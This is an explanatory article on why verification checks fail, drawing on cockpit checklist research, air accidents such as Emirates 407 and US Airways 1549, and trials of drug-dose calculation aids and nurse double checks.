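The 43 cases of answering without looking are especially relevant to verification because the pilots appeared to complete the check. One captain was looking down at his flight bag when he answered "closed" to the doors item. The aft cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake. Another captain answered "on" for an air supply that was off, although he was looking straight at the switch. Berman judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, so he would have missed anyone who faced the right panel but looked elsewhere.

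A pilot may wrongly confirm a checklist item for at least two reasons. The pilot may answer from the memory of having set the switch a few minutes earlier, or may look at the switch and see it in its usual position even when it is not. Flight Safety Australia's *One thing at a time*, a short history of the checklist, gives both explanations, along with habit and time pressure. Of these, only time pressure clearly gets worse as a list gets longer.

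A second checklist may not help if the same expectation carries over. Reliability analysts would call such checks highly dependent. On one of the 60 flights, Berman and Dismukes report, a first officer forgot to put the cabin pressure system into flight mode. The crew then ran two checklists that covered the relevant panel and didn't notice the error. In 2005, the pilots of a Helios Airways 737 missed a similar error three times, once during set-up and twice while running checklists. Maintenance workers had apparently left the pressure system in manual. The pilots lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed, and all 121 people on board died.

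Accidents in which the crew forgets an essential task and the checklist does not catch it are rare, but they are a noticeable share of serious accidents. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, looked at 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. Five were of this kind, but that count does not show how many forgotten tasks checklists did catch, since those flights landed safely and were not in the sample.

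To make pilots look before they answer, Degani and Wiener recommend that they read out the actual value, such as "altimeters 30.10", instead of saying "checked" or "set". They quote a pilot whose crew answered "checked and set" with a landing speed still on the display, and noticed only during the take-off roll. Reading out a value takes about as long as saying "checked and set", but it doesn't guarantee that the pilot looks. On Delta flight 1141, the first officer gave the required response, "fifteen, fifteen, green light", with the flaps up.

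Pointing to each item may be harder to do automatically. Berman saw one pilot point to each item on the overhead panel as he answered, which drew both pilots' eyes to the switch and slowed the reading slightly. Berman and Dismukes recommend this technique and argue that a few extra seconds make a check much more effective, though they did not measure by how much. A shorter list could help indirectly if pilots spend the time saved on looking.

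### Flight 1549 and the unfinished checklist

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of birds about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), describes how the aircraft ended up in the Hudson River. It was approaching 3,000 feet when it hit the birds, according to SKYbrary's *A320, vicinity LaGuardia New York USA, 2009*, and climbed no higher than about 3,060 feet, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*. The captain landed on the water about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries.

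The captain of flight 1549 took the controls and asked the first officer for the checklist for the loss of both engines. SKYbrary reports that the checklist had three parts over three pages and that its designers had assumed a failure above 20,000 feet. At the flight's average rate of descent, a crew starting from 20,000 feet would have had about 23 minutes. The crew of flight 1549 got through most of the first part and did not start the other two.

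Some of the steps the pilots reached were of little use. Restarting the engines required a certain airspeed, and both pilots realised that they were too low to gain it, even in a dive. The steps they did not reach included preparations for landing on water. Nobody pressed the button that closes valves and vents below the waterline, for example. Pressing it would probably have made little difference on this flight, because the impact tore much larger holes in the fuselage.

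The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity, before asking for the checklist. The NTSB found that this improved the outcome of the ditching by securing a primary source of electrical power. But one experienced captain remembering the right step under extreme pressure is a poor basis for expecting other crews to do the same.

The NTSB concluded that the checklist did not fully apply to the situation but was the most applicable one in the handbook, and that the crew were right to use it. Investigators also thought the crew would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for a failure at low altitude. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to write such a checklist and airlines to adopt it. It also asked for comprehensive guidelines on emergency checklists.

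The checklist used on flight 1549 was long, but the larger problem was that it suited a different emergency. A one-page version with only the restart steps would have let the crew finish, but it would have given them no guidance on ditching. A separate low-altitude list can leave out whatever takes too much height or time, because the original list still covers failures at cruising altitude. However, the crew then has to choose the right list, which adds a decision when they have little time. The conclusion that the crew would have been more likely to finish a separate list is a reasonable judgement about one flight, but the accident does not show how much such a list would help.

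### Ordering and shortening emergency checklists

Burian (2006), a NASA researcher, set out many of the same considerations in *Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation*, a little over two years before flight 1549. She analysed paper and electronic checklists, interviewed pilots and designers, and watched crews in simulators and on flights. She measures a checklist's length both physically and by the time it takes to read it and do what it requires. She counts mental effort as part of the checklist's workload, and wants designers to consider that workload together with the crew's other tasks in that phase of flight. Measured by time, a one-line item that takes a minute of arithmetic is longer than several lines about switches.

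Burian bases the order of items first on how quickly the situation can get worse. A checklist for a fire in flight should put guidance on making an emergency landing near the beginning, so that the crew begins descending before the fire disables them or the aircraft. The order must also give the aircraft's systems time to respond. If a system needs ten seconds to respond to one step, the next step must come at least ten seconds later, even if this slows the crew down.

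Some items can safely be left out of an emergency checklist. Burian considers landing guidance unnecessary in the checklist for overheated air from an engine, because crews can usually deal with that problem without an emergency landing. Turner and Huntley had proposed a stricter rule, that an emergency checklist should contain only the items needed to combat the emergency. Read narrowly, that rule would be risky in a fire because it would exclude landing guidance, which doesn't help put out the fire but may save the crew.

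Dropping items also assumes that the designer has foreseen the circumstances. Pilots have run into difficulty when the hydraulics failed during taxi and the checklist covered only a failure in the air. Burian therefore wants a checklist to include actions for every phase of flight in which a crew might need it. Designers often do this with separate sets of steps for different situations, which keeps each path fairly short. But the crew then has to find the right set and sometimes jump to another checklist or a performance table, which makes the procedure more complex.

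Having pilots memorise steps instead of reading them saves time, which is probably most attractive when seconds matter, but stress makes the steps harder to carry out. According to Burian, stress and high workload reduce people's ability to hold information in mind, do mental arithmetic and switch between tasks. She nevertheless found it was not uncommon for emergency checklists to require several steps from memory and complex mental calculations. The other pilot also has no written line to check a memorised step against.

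People under stress also tend to fix their attention on the most obvious threat, such as a fuel gauge that is falling quickly, and miss other information. Burian suggests adding reminders to the checklist about things the crew may forget or overlook. More detail reduces the load on memory but takes longer to read, and she says designers have always faced the dilemma of how much to include. She does not specify how many items are too many.

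Finding that number would take an experiment in which similar crews face the same failure with checklists of different lengths. Field observation and accident reports cannot isolate the effect of length, because the crew, aircraft, workload and list content also vary. The experiments that Degani and Wiener cite compared computer displays with paper. Crews made fewer errors with the computer, although in one experiment they finished faster on paper. Memory steps need a similar test. Turner and Huntley asked in 1991 for research on how these steps affect the speed and accuracy of emergency procedures, and Burian's advice on them 15 years later still relied on general findings about stress.

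## Removing calculations from drug doses and take-off speeds

Nurses resuscitating children, like pilots in an emergency, sometimes have to do arithmetic under stress. Researchers have compared how people handle the same emergency with and without the arithmetic for drug doses, but not for cockpit checklists.

### One infusion, step by step

A doctor orders a continuous infusion of dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a 7 kg boy at 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Most intravenous drugs for children come in vials made for adults, according to *Evaluating the Economic Impact of the PedAMINES App in Reducing Medication Errors*, so the nurse has to work out how much to draw up and how far to dilute it. Suppose the vial holds 200 mg in 5 ml, and the nurse wants to fill a 50 ml syringe and run the pump at 1 ml an hour.

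| Step | Correct value | A possible error | Resulting dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh the boy | 7 kg | Recording 15.4 pounds as kilograms | 2.2 times too high |
| Dose per minute | 5 × 7 = 35 micrograms | Forgetting the weight | 7 times too low |
| Dose per hour | 35 × 60 = 2,100 micrograms | Forgetting the 60 | 60 times too low |
| Convert to milligrams | 2,100 ÷ 1,000 = 2.1 mg | Dividing by 100 | 10 times too high |
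| Drug in the syringe | 2.1 × 50 = 105 mg | Calculating for 20 ml, then filling to 50 ml | 2.5 times too low |
| Volume from the vial | 105 ÷ 40 = 2.6 ml | Reading 200 mg per vial as 200 mg per ml | 5 times too low |
| Set the pump | 1 ml an hour | Entering 10 | 10 times too high |

The five steps in the middle are calculations, and software can do all of them. Someone still has to get the measurement in the first step and the entry in the last step right.

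### Trials that removed the arithmetic

The order for the 7 kg boy comes from a randomised trial at Geneva Children's Hospital. In *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery*, Siebert, Ehrler and colleagues (2017) asked 20 emergency nurses to prepare the infusion during a simulated cardiac arrest. Ten used PedAMINES, a tablet app that calculates the amounts from the child's weight and lists the steps. The other ten used a standard infusion-rate table, which requires the nurse to do some of the arithmetic. The groups then swapped methods and prepared a second drug, noradrenaline.

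| | App | Rate table |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations with an error | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Mean time from order to delivery, dopamine | 214 seconds | 391 seconds |
| Mean time from order to delivery, noradrenaline | 222 seconds | 277 seconds |

Five of the eight dopamine errors were overdoses of 2 to 53 times the prescribed amount. Two of the six noradrenaline errors produced the right dose by luck, so 12 of the 20 conventional preparations would have given the boy a wrong dose.

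This is a very large difference for such a small trial, but zero errors in 20 attempts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 17%. The app's inventors also ran the trial and played the rest of the resuscitation team. They told every nurse the boy's correct weight, so the trial did not test what happens when a nurse enters a wrong one.

Later trials found similar results. *Handheld Computer Devices to Support Clinical Decision-making in Acute Nursing Practice* reports a trial with 128 nurses in three Swiss emergency departments, which again found significantly fewer errors and shorter times. In *Effect of a Mobile App on Prehospital Medication Errors*, a simulation trial of ambulance care, 66 of 74 adrenaline doses prepared with the app were exactly right. For conventionally prepared doses, the share was that high only if deviations of up to 92% from the prescribed dose were counted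 as correct. About one in nine adrenaline doses prepared with the app was still inexact. Some participants may have drawn up the wrong volume, since the app calculates the volume but a person has to measure it.

Moreira and colleagues (2015) tested prefilled syringes with coloured bands marking the volume for each size of child, which removed the need to calculate doses. Ten teams, each made up of an emergency physician and a nurse, treated simulated children in cardiac arrest. *Intravenous therapy device labeling in Intensive Care Units* summarises what appears to be the same trial. With conventional syringes, teams took an average of 47 seconds to give a drug and made critical dosing errors in 17% of 118 doses. With the prefilled syringes, they took an average of 19 seconds and made no critical dosing errors in 123 doses. Since the same few teams gave all of these doses, the result is less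 certain than the number of doses suggests.

The colour bands replace a calculation with a lookup, but the lookup can also start from a wrong value. The bands match a tape that estimates a child's weight from their length. Siebert and colleagues cite studies in which this tape predicted weight inaccurately for 20–30% of children, especially those under- or overweight. A team that picks the wrong colour will measure out the wrong dose even if it fills the syringe exactly to the band.

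Not every prefilled syringe makes dosing safer. *Analysis of an Intervention for Emergency Medical Services Personnel*, a study that ran simulations with ambulance crews, advised against giving infants adrenaline directly from the standard prefilled syringe, which holds 1 mg in 10 ml. The usual dose in cardiac arrest is 0.01 mg per kilogram, so that syringe contains about 14 doses for a 7 kg infant. The study recommended drawing small doses into a 1 ml syringe, which adds a step but limits how much a hurried paramedic can inject by mistake.

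How a label states the concentration can also add arithmetic. *Autoinjectors Preferred for Intramuscular Epinephrine in Anaphylaxis and Allergic Reactions* notes that adrenaline has traditionally come in two strengths, labelled 1:1,000 and 1:10,000. The first means 1 gram in 1,000 ml, or 1 mg per ml, and the second is a tenth as strong. The 7 kg boy needs 0.07 mg, which is 0.7 ml of the weaker solution. If a nurse draws up 0.7 ml of the stronger solution instead, the syringe looks the same but holds ten times the intended dose.

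In *The Effect of Drug Concentration Expression on Epinephrine Dosing Errors*, Wheeler and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 28 doctors to treat a simulated child with a severe allergic reaction, using adrenaline labelled either as a ratio or in milligrams per millilitre. The doctors with ratio labels gave too much adrenaline on average and took longer to give it. Printing the concentration in milligrams per millilitre removes a conversion without removing a check.

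All of these results come from simulations, and there is much less evidence from real patients. Ambreen, Hussain and colleagues (2024), in *Prediluted-prefilled color-labeled medication syringes decrease time to administration and dosing error*, observed nurses giving dopamine to 40 patients in neonatal and paediatric critical care. They reported faster administration and fewer dosing errors with syringes that the hospital pharmacy had diluted and filled. A study of 40 patients could hardly show whether fewer children came to harm. Pharmacy staff can do the calculation outside an emergency, but a mistake there could affect a whole batch of syringes.

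### A wrong digit in Melbourne

Software now does most of airline pilots' take-off arithmetic. Pilots used to work out the speeds and engine power for each take-off from charts and tables, but now they type the aircraft's weight and the conditions into a laptop, which calculates both.

On 20 March 2009, the crew of Emirates flight 407 were preparing an Airbus A340 to fly from Melbourne to Dubai. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau describes what followed in the ATSB's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011). The aircraft weighed 361.9 tonnes. The first officer meant to add a tonne for last-minute changes and enter 362.9, but he typed 262.9, probably by hitting the 2 instead of the 3 next to it. Investigators later ran both weights through one of the aircraft's laptops:

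| | Weight typed (262.9 t) | Weight intended (362.9 t) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which to raise the nose | 145 knots | 161 knots |
| Minimum safe speed after take-off | 154 knots | 173 knots |
| Temperature setting that reduces engine thrust (higher means less thrust) | 74°C | 43°C |
| Green dot speed | 225 knots | 265 knots |

The laptop correctly calculated the take-off speeds for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. The actual aircraft had taken off at similarly low weights, 246 and 267 tonnes, on two of its previous three flights.

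At 145 knots the first officer pulled back to raise the nose, but the aircraft did not leave the ground, and its tail struck the runway. The captain applied full thrust. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, lifted off over the grass and hit a light and several antennae. The crew dumped fuel over the bay and landed safely, with 257 passengers on board.

### Five checks that passed the error

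The airline's procedures included five checks that could have caught a wrong weight. Three involved the green dot speed or the flight plan. Green dot is the aircraft's most efficient speed with flaps and landing gear retracted, and it depends mainly on weight. The first officer had copied the laptop's results, including the wrong weight, onto the flight plan.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| The captain silently reviews the figures typed into the laptop | He started, but other tasks and conversation in the cockpit distracted him |
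| The pilots compare the laptop's weight aloud with the weight in the aircraft's own computer | They left it out, probably because the first officer was busy with the air traffic control clearance |
| Both pilots silently compare the computer's weight with the one on the flight plan | They either skipped it or missed the difference |
| The first officer reads both weights aloud | He read 361.9 from the computer, then read 262.9 on the flight plan as "326.9" and changed it to "362.9" |
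| The captain compares the computer's green dot speed with the laptop's | The speeds were 265 and 225 knots, and he answered "yes" |

The third check was easy to skip because the written procedure was ambiguous, and a pilot could think the check applied only if the weight had changed. The check also came soon after another comparison of the same two weights, so it may have seemed redundant.

In the fourth check, the first officer noticed that something was wrong. He thought he had miscopied the number from the laptop, so he changed the 2 on the flight plan to a 3. This corrected the copy but left the speeds unchanged. The captain heard the two matching weights he was listening for.

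The fifth check had the best chance of catching the error, because the two speeds came from different computers with separately entered weights. They should have agreed to within 2 knots but were 40 apart. The captain hesitated before he answered. The investigators suggest that he was relying on memory, since he had not written the laptop's figure in its place on his flight plan, and that he looked for a difference in the last digit, which was 5 in both numbers. The first officer was also used to checking the right-hand digits of a weight, because the errors he had seen before were small.

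The five checks were far from independent. The same busy few minutes disrupted the first two, and both pilots trusted the later checks to catch anything the earlier ones missed. The first officer thought the temperature setting seemed high and meant to look into it, but other tasks distracted him. Lack of time doesn't explain the failure, since the aircraft left the gate seven minutes early.

### The same kind of error elsewhere

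The ATSB's *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors* (2011) found 31 similar accidents and incidents in high-capacity aircraft between January 1989 and June 2009, 20 of them international and 11 Australian. Crews had used the wrong figure, mistyped the right one, failed to update a figure or left one out.

Some of the errors were very similar. A Boeing 747 crew handwrote a take-off weight of 247.4 tonnes on a data card instead of 347.4, and that aircraft also struck its tail. At Copenhagen in 1999 and Shanghai in 2005, crews entered the zero fuel weight (the weight of the loaded aircraft without its fuel) instead of the take-off weight. At Halifax, Canada, in 2004, the crew of a Boeing 747 freighter used the weight from the previous flight, and all seven people on board died.

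Each of these weights was a valid value for another flight or another field on the screen. An arithmetic slip can produce an absurd result, such as a dose that needs 30 vials, but an entry error often replaces one ordinary value with another. The software then uses the wrong value to calculate every speed and setting, so the results agree with each other and nothing looks wrong.

The 31 cases do not show how often crews make these errors, or how often the usual checks work. A French study that the Bureau cites found that such errors are frequent and that crews and airlines generally catch them. The pilots of flight 407 had also seen their procedures catch laptop errors before, which is partly why they trusted the procedures. The cases also do not show that laptops are worse than charts. The 747 crew made their 100-tonne error with a pen, and the laptop removes steps where people could make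 mistakes. But the crew also sees less of the calculation on a laptop, and both pilots of flight 407 said they felt "out of the loop" when using it.

### Estimating the answer first

Repeating the calculation on flight 407 would not have helped, because with 262.9 entered as the weight, the laptop would have returned the same speeds every time. The pilots did something similar when they compared the speeds in the aircraft's computer with those on the flight plan. Both sets had come from the laptop, and they matched. In reliability analysis, such a check is called completely dependent on the first calculation.

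A rough estimate from other data would have exposed the error at once. The zero fuel weight was 226.6 tonnes and the aircraft carried about 135 tonnes of fuel, so it had to weigh around 360 tonnes. A weight of 262.9 tonnes would have meant only 36 tonnes of fuel for a 14-hour flight. A pilot who accepts anything within 10% of the estimate would reject 262.9, which is 28% too low, but would accept an error of a tonne or two, which matters much less. A transposition such as 326.9 would be borderline.

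The estimate has to start from the facts of this flight. A general sense of what looks normal was no use to the crew, because in the two months before the accident they had flown several types of Airbus at weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes, with take-off speeds that varied by more than 50 knots. All four pilots on board had seen figures similar to the wrong ones in this type of aircraft, and the captain and first officer said that such figures had become "just numbers".

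A nurse can estimate a dose in the same way. The boy's syringe needs about 100 mg of dopamine, or half a vial, so if an app calls for five vials, one of its numbers must be wrong. But if someone has recorded the boy's weight in pounds, a nurse who works from the same chart will get the same wrong answer, and so will a second nurse who redoes the calculation. The estimate is independent only if the nurse bases it on the boy himself, for instance on his age or his size on the bed.

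Making the estimate before seeing the answer also helps. The ATSB similarly distinguishes between passively comparing an entry with another source and actively recalculating it. The green dot check shows the weakness of comparison, since the captain had a sound second figure available and still accepted the first. None of these trials or investigations measured how often a rough estimate catches an entry error, so the argument for estimating is based on how the errors arise.

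After the accident, Emirates required each pilot to do the take-off calculation separately, and put a second laptop in each cockpit that lacked one. Unlike a rough estimate, this catches small slips as well as large ones, but it takes more work, and if both pilots read the same wrong figure from the same document, their results will still match.

Software can also make the comparison. The ATSB suggested that crews could enter the zero fuel weight, the fuel and the take-off weight into the laptop, which would check that the first two add up to the third. Crews would have to type one more number than strictly necessary, making the procedure slightly longer but safer. Airbus developed a function that compares the speeds a pilot enters with limits based on the weight in the aircraft's own computer. In a simulation with flight 407's figures, it displayed a warning.

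Measuring the aircraft's acceleration on the runway would be an even more independent check, because a heavy aircraft with too little thrust gains speed slowly whatever weight the crew typed. In 2011 the ATSB recommended that the FAA address the lack of any means for crews to detect poor acceleration. The FAA had said it had previously considered monitoring systems and found their complexity more of a problem than relying on good airmanship. Flight 407 is evidence against relying on airmanship alone, because all four pilots thought the acceleration was typical of a heavy A340, and the two at the controls noticed nothing wrong until they were near the end of the runway.

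## Second checkers and specific checklists for medicines

In hospitals, one nurse prepares a dose and a second verifies it before the patient gets it, much as the two pilots of flight 407 checked each other's figures. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 94 of 97 hospitals required this double check for injected chemotherapy, 82 for intravenous drugs and 81 for children's doses.

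Suppose a 12 kg child is prescribed 15 mg/kg of paracetamol as a 24 mg/ml syrup. The right dose is 180 mg, or 7.5 ml, but the first nurse miscalculates and draws up 10 ml. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the chart and works out 7.5 ml before looking at the syringe, so the error is obvious. In a primed check, the first nurse asks, "Can you check this 10 ml of paracetamol?" The second nurse sees 10 ml of paracetamol and agrees without repeating the calculation. Priming also encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects, so the second nurse might have agreed even if the syringe had held 12 ml.

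### A wrong vial and a wrong dose

Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses on a simulated patient. They planted two errors, a vial of the wrong drug and a wrong dose for the patient's weight. They randomly assigned each pair to give either midazolam, a sedative that needed only a single check under hospital policy, or insulin, which needed a double check. Koyama and colleagues (2020) give the results in their systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*:

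| | Single check (22 pairs) | Double check (21 pairs) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 19.9 (1.0 to 408.5) |
| Found the wrong dose | 9% | 33% | 5.0 (0.9 to 27.7) |

A nurse can catch a wrong vial by comparing its label with the order. The dose error was harder to catch because it was in the prescription itself, according to Pfeiffer (2020). Pfeiffer defines a check as a comparison of information from two sources, and in this case the syringe and the order match. To catch the error, the nurse has to work out the right dose for the patient's weight and then doubt the prescriber, which Pfeiffer classes as critical thinking rather than checking. A second nurse may have helped, but two thirds of the pairs who double-checked still missed the wrong dose.

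The two groups gave different drugs, so the trial did not isolate the effect of the second nurse. Nurses know that insulin is dangerous and may check it more carefully whatever the policy. If one check finds 54% of wrong vials, two independent checks should find about 79%. For the wrong dose, the same calculation gives 17%. The pairs giving insulin exceeded both figures, which suggests that each nurse was also more careful, though with so few pairs it could be chance. Four of the 22 single-check pairs double-checked anyway, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was.

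Koyama and colleagues count the trial as showing no significant association between double checks and errors, but PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* counts it in favour of double checks. The wrong-vial result is fairly persuasive evidence of a benefit for that error, but the interval for the wrong dose is wide enough to include no benefit.

### Two checklists for chemotherapy pumps

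White and colleagues (2010) varied the checklist rather than the number of checkers. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites their experiment. Ten nurses from a Toronto chemotherapy unit each checked 14 infusion pumps that an actor playing a colleague had programmed. They used the unit's old checklist for seven pumps and a new one for the other seven, while looking after their own simulated patients and dealing with interruptions.

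The old list began with the total dose and the duration of the infusion, which were on the drug label and the order but not on the pump, so nurses looked at the label or the order first and knew what to expect when they turned to the pump. The new list began with six items in the same order as the pump's screens. It also had a specific item for comparing the name and record number on the patient's armband with the label. The researchers added a reminder of the "five rights" (right patient, drug, dose, route and time) and a stop sign prompting nurses to consider whether the order made sense.

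| Error planted | Found with old list | Found with new list | Change to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pump setting | 54 of 60 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | New order of items |
| Wrong patient | 3 of 20 (15%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | Specific item added |
| Label did not match the order | 9 of 20 (45%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | None |
| Order unsuitable for the patient | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | General reminder added |

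Only the difference in detecting wrong-patient errors was statistically significant. White and colleagues reported overall detection of 38% with the old list and 55% with the new one, but they weighted the four types of error equally. Counting each planted error once gives 51% and 58%. This improvement is much smaller because nearly half of the errors were wrong pump settings.

Nurses detected far more wrong-patient errors with the new list, although it was longer. Checks took no longer, even though nurses had to go to the bedside for the armband item. The average check took 1 minute 55 seconds with the new list and 2 minutes 16 seconds with the old one, a difference that was not significant. The old form already had an instruction at the top to compare the label with the armband, so both lists nominally covered the same checks. Nurses caught more errors with the new list because it made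 that instruction an item at the point where they needed it.

Adding words alone did not help, however. The stop sign also lengthened the list, and nobody using it found an unsuitable order. Detecting these errors, like detecting the wrong dose in Douglass and colleagues' trial, required clinical knowledge, and a nurse who has just compared a series of numbers may find it hard to switch to that kind of thinking.

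In this experiment, a specific instruction mattered more than a short list. But White and colleagues did not compare a long specific list with a short one, so the result doesn't show that length is harmless. The armband item was also new to the nurses, who had used the old list for months, and some of its effect could fade as it becomes routine.

Trying to make the check more independent did not improve detection. The researchers think this only moved the confirmation bias to a later step. A nurse copied the pump's values onto the form without knowing the medication order, but could still wrongly see a match when comparing the form with the order.

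Specific items also help only if people carry them out. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors, the double check had seven items, and the median participant performed one. Fewer than half of participants checked the dose, which was the most commonly checked item.

### Double checks on real wards

Koyama and colleagues looked for evidence that double checks reduce errors in hospitals. They found 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One was Douglass and colleagues' simulation, and another reported only whether nurses followed the double-checking policy. The third, by Härkänen and colleagues (2015), observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

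The larger trials had serious weaknesses. Kruse and colleagues (1992) compared single and double checks over 129,234 doses on geriatric wards in Australia and recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. That is about one fewer recorded error per 1,160 doses, but the trial counted some types of error only if staff volunteered a report. In a trial of insulin injections, Modic and colleagues (2016) searched the records for errors in the single-check group but relied on nurses in the double-check group to report their own. This difference favored double checks, yet they had no significant effect once the analysis allowed for repeated doses by the same nurse.

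Nurses in the 13 studies carried out between 52% and 97% of the double checks that policy required. At a British children's hospital, Alsulami and colleagues (2014) broke the process into 15 steps. Nurses double-checked 11 of the steps at least 90% of the time, but they double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time, the lowest rate of any step. A second, independent answer would probably be most useful for that calculation.

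Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. In Douglass and colleagues' trial, nurses found both errors more often during independent checks, but the researchers had not assigned pairs to one kind of check or the other. The weak results could therefore mean either that double checks don't work or that nurses rarely carry out the independent checks that would.

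Johanna Westbrook, one of the review's authors, led a much larger study, published in 2021, at a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses, and recorded how they checked each one. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the doses with the patients' charts.

| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
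| Doses | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent double check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed double check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
| Incomplete or no double check | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses, with double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The hospital's policy explained step by step, with a flow chart, how to keep the check independent, so vague instructions were not the problem. Nurses almost always did the double check, but they primed each other by saying what to expect, so the study provides very little evidence about independent checks. When the policy required a check, nurses made about as many errors with a primed check as without one. The comparison group was small and included some partial checks, so a modest benefit is still possible. Each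 check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

When double-checking was optional, double-checked doses had fewer errors. Less experienced nurses asked for a second check more often, perhaps when they were unsure, which is when a colleague is most likely to help. But nurses also double-checked more when they were not doing two tasks at once. The analysis adjusted for this and for other differences between the doses, but calmer working conditions may still explain part of the lower error rate.

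Some other observational research is more favourable to double-checking. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of errors in public and private hospitals, found that errors were less likely to be harmful if staff had double-checked the medicine. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units and found that those that double-checked preparation only for high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked everything. But units with no double check did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. That would be odd if the checks prevented the errors, and units also differ in how willingly they report errors.

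### A trial of independent checks

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a trial published in March 2026, required nurses to do their double checks independently. It ran 41 two-hour simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and planted errors in the medicines. Each pair worked under both single and independent double checking.

| | Single check | Independent double check |
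|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% of errors found | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The small drop among the less experienced nurses was not significant, but the gain among the experienced ones was. If two nurses who each find 66.3% of errors worked independently, they would find about 89% between them. The pairs found 77.7%, close to the 77.5% that THERP's formula for high dependence predicts. So the two checks are far from independent even when the second nurse works out the answer alone. One reason may be that early-career nurses checked less carefully when they knew a colleague would follow. In the trial, they found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

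The double check took five minutes longer per set of medicines. It also probably helps less on a ward, where nurses hardly ever check independently if nurses in Sydney are typical.

### Social loafing

Psychologists call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. People are more likely to do it when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the task, and when both do the same work. All three conditions often apply to a second check.

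Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist in Berlin, has measured the effect in a series of experiments. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count cross-checked the system less and found 25% fewer of its failures than people working alone. As a result, pairs did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they each monitored as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

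The partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The other half believed a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw its marks around the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session but missed five in the last quarter. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2.

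Both groups spent about the same time on each picture, so timing the inspections would not have revealed a difference between them. Both also uncovered about 90% of each picture and said they had tried hard. Students in the robot group apparently looked at the defects without noticing them, much like the pilots who looked straight at a wrong switch.

The result is fairly fragile because it rests on five defects per person and would not reach the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. Social loafing is also only one possible cause. Students working alone had 24 defects to find in every quarter, while those working after the robot had seen 240 pictures with no unmarked defects. People's usual reluctance to report rare targets could produce the same gap without any loss of effort. The students were also not really relying on the robot's work, since the researchers had placed the marks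 themselves.

Whether the second person sees the first one's findings also matters. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), participants searched simulated mammograms for a rare letter E hidden among Fs. When the second inspector did not see the first one's marks, neither reduced their effort. People working alone found 40% of the targets and two-person teams found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two people working independently. The teams also raised more false alarms, about three in 320 pictures compared with fewer than two for one person.

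In a second experiment, the later inspectors did see the earlier marks. They searched for less time but found as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, and teams still found more targets than one person did. Social loafing therefore reduces the value of a second check but does not always eliminate it. Most of these participants searched pictures in a laboratory for about an hour. A nurse who has worked with the same trusted colleague for years may loaf more, or may feel more responsible because a real child will receive the dose.

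### Changing what people check

In *Improving Human Reliability On Checking*, Toru Nakata argues that repeating the same check adds little, and that designers should first change the question. He would have checkers report something they cannot guess, so that they can't answer yes without looking, much as Degani and Wiener wanted pilots to read out actual values. The list could ask how bright a light is, or when somebody switched it on, instead of "Is the light on?" For the child's paracetamol, the second nurse could write down the volume the child needs before seeing the syringe, instead of ticking "dose correct".

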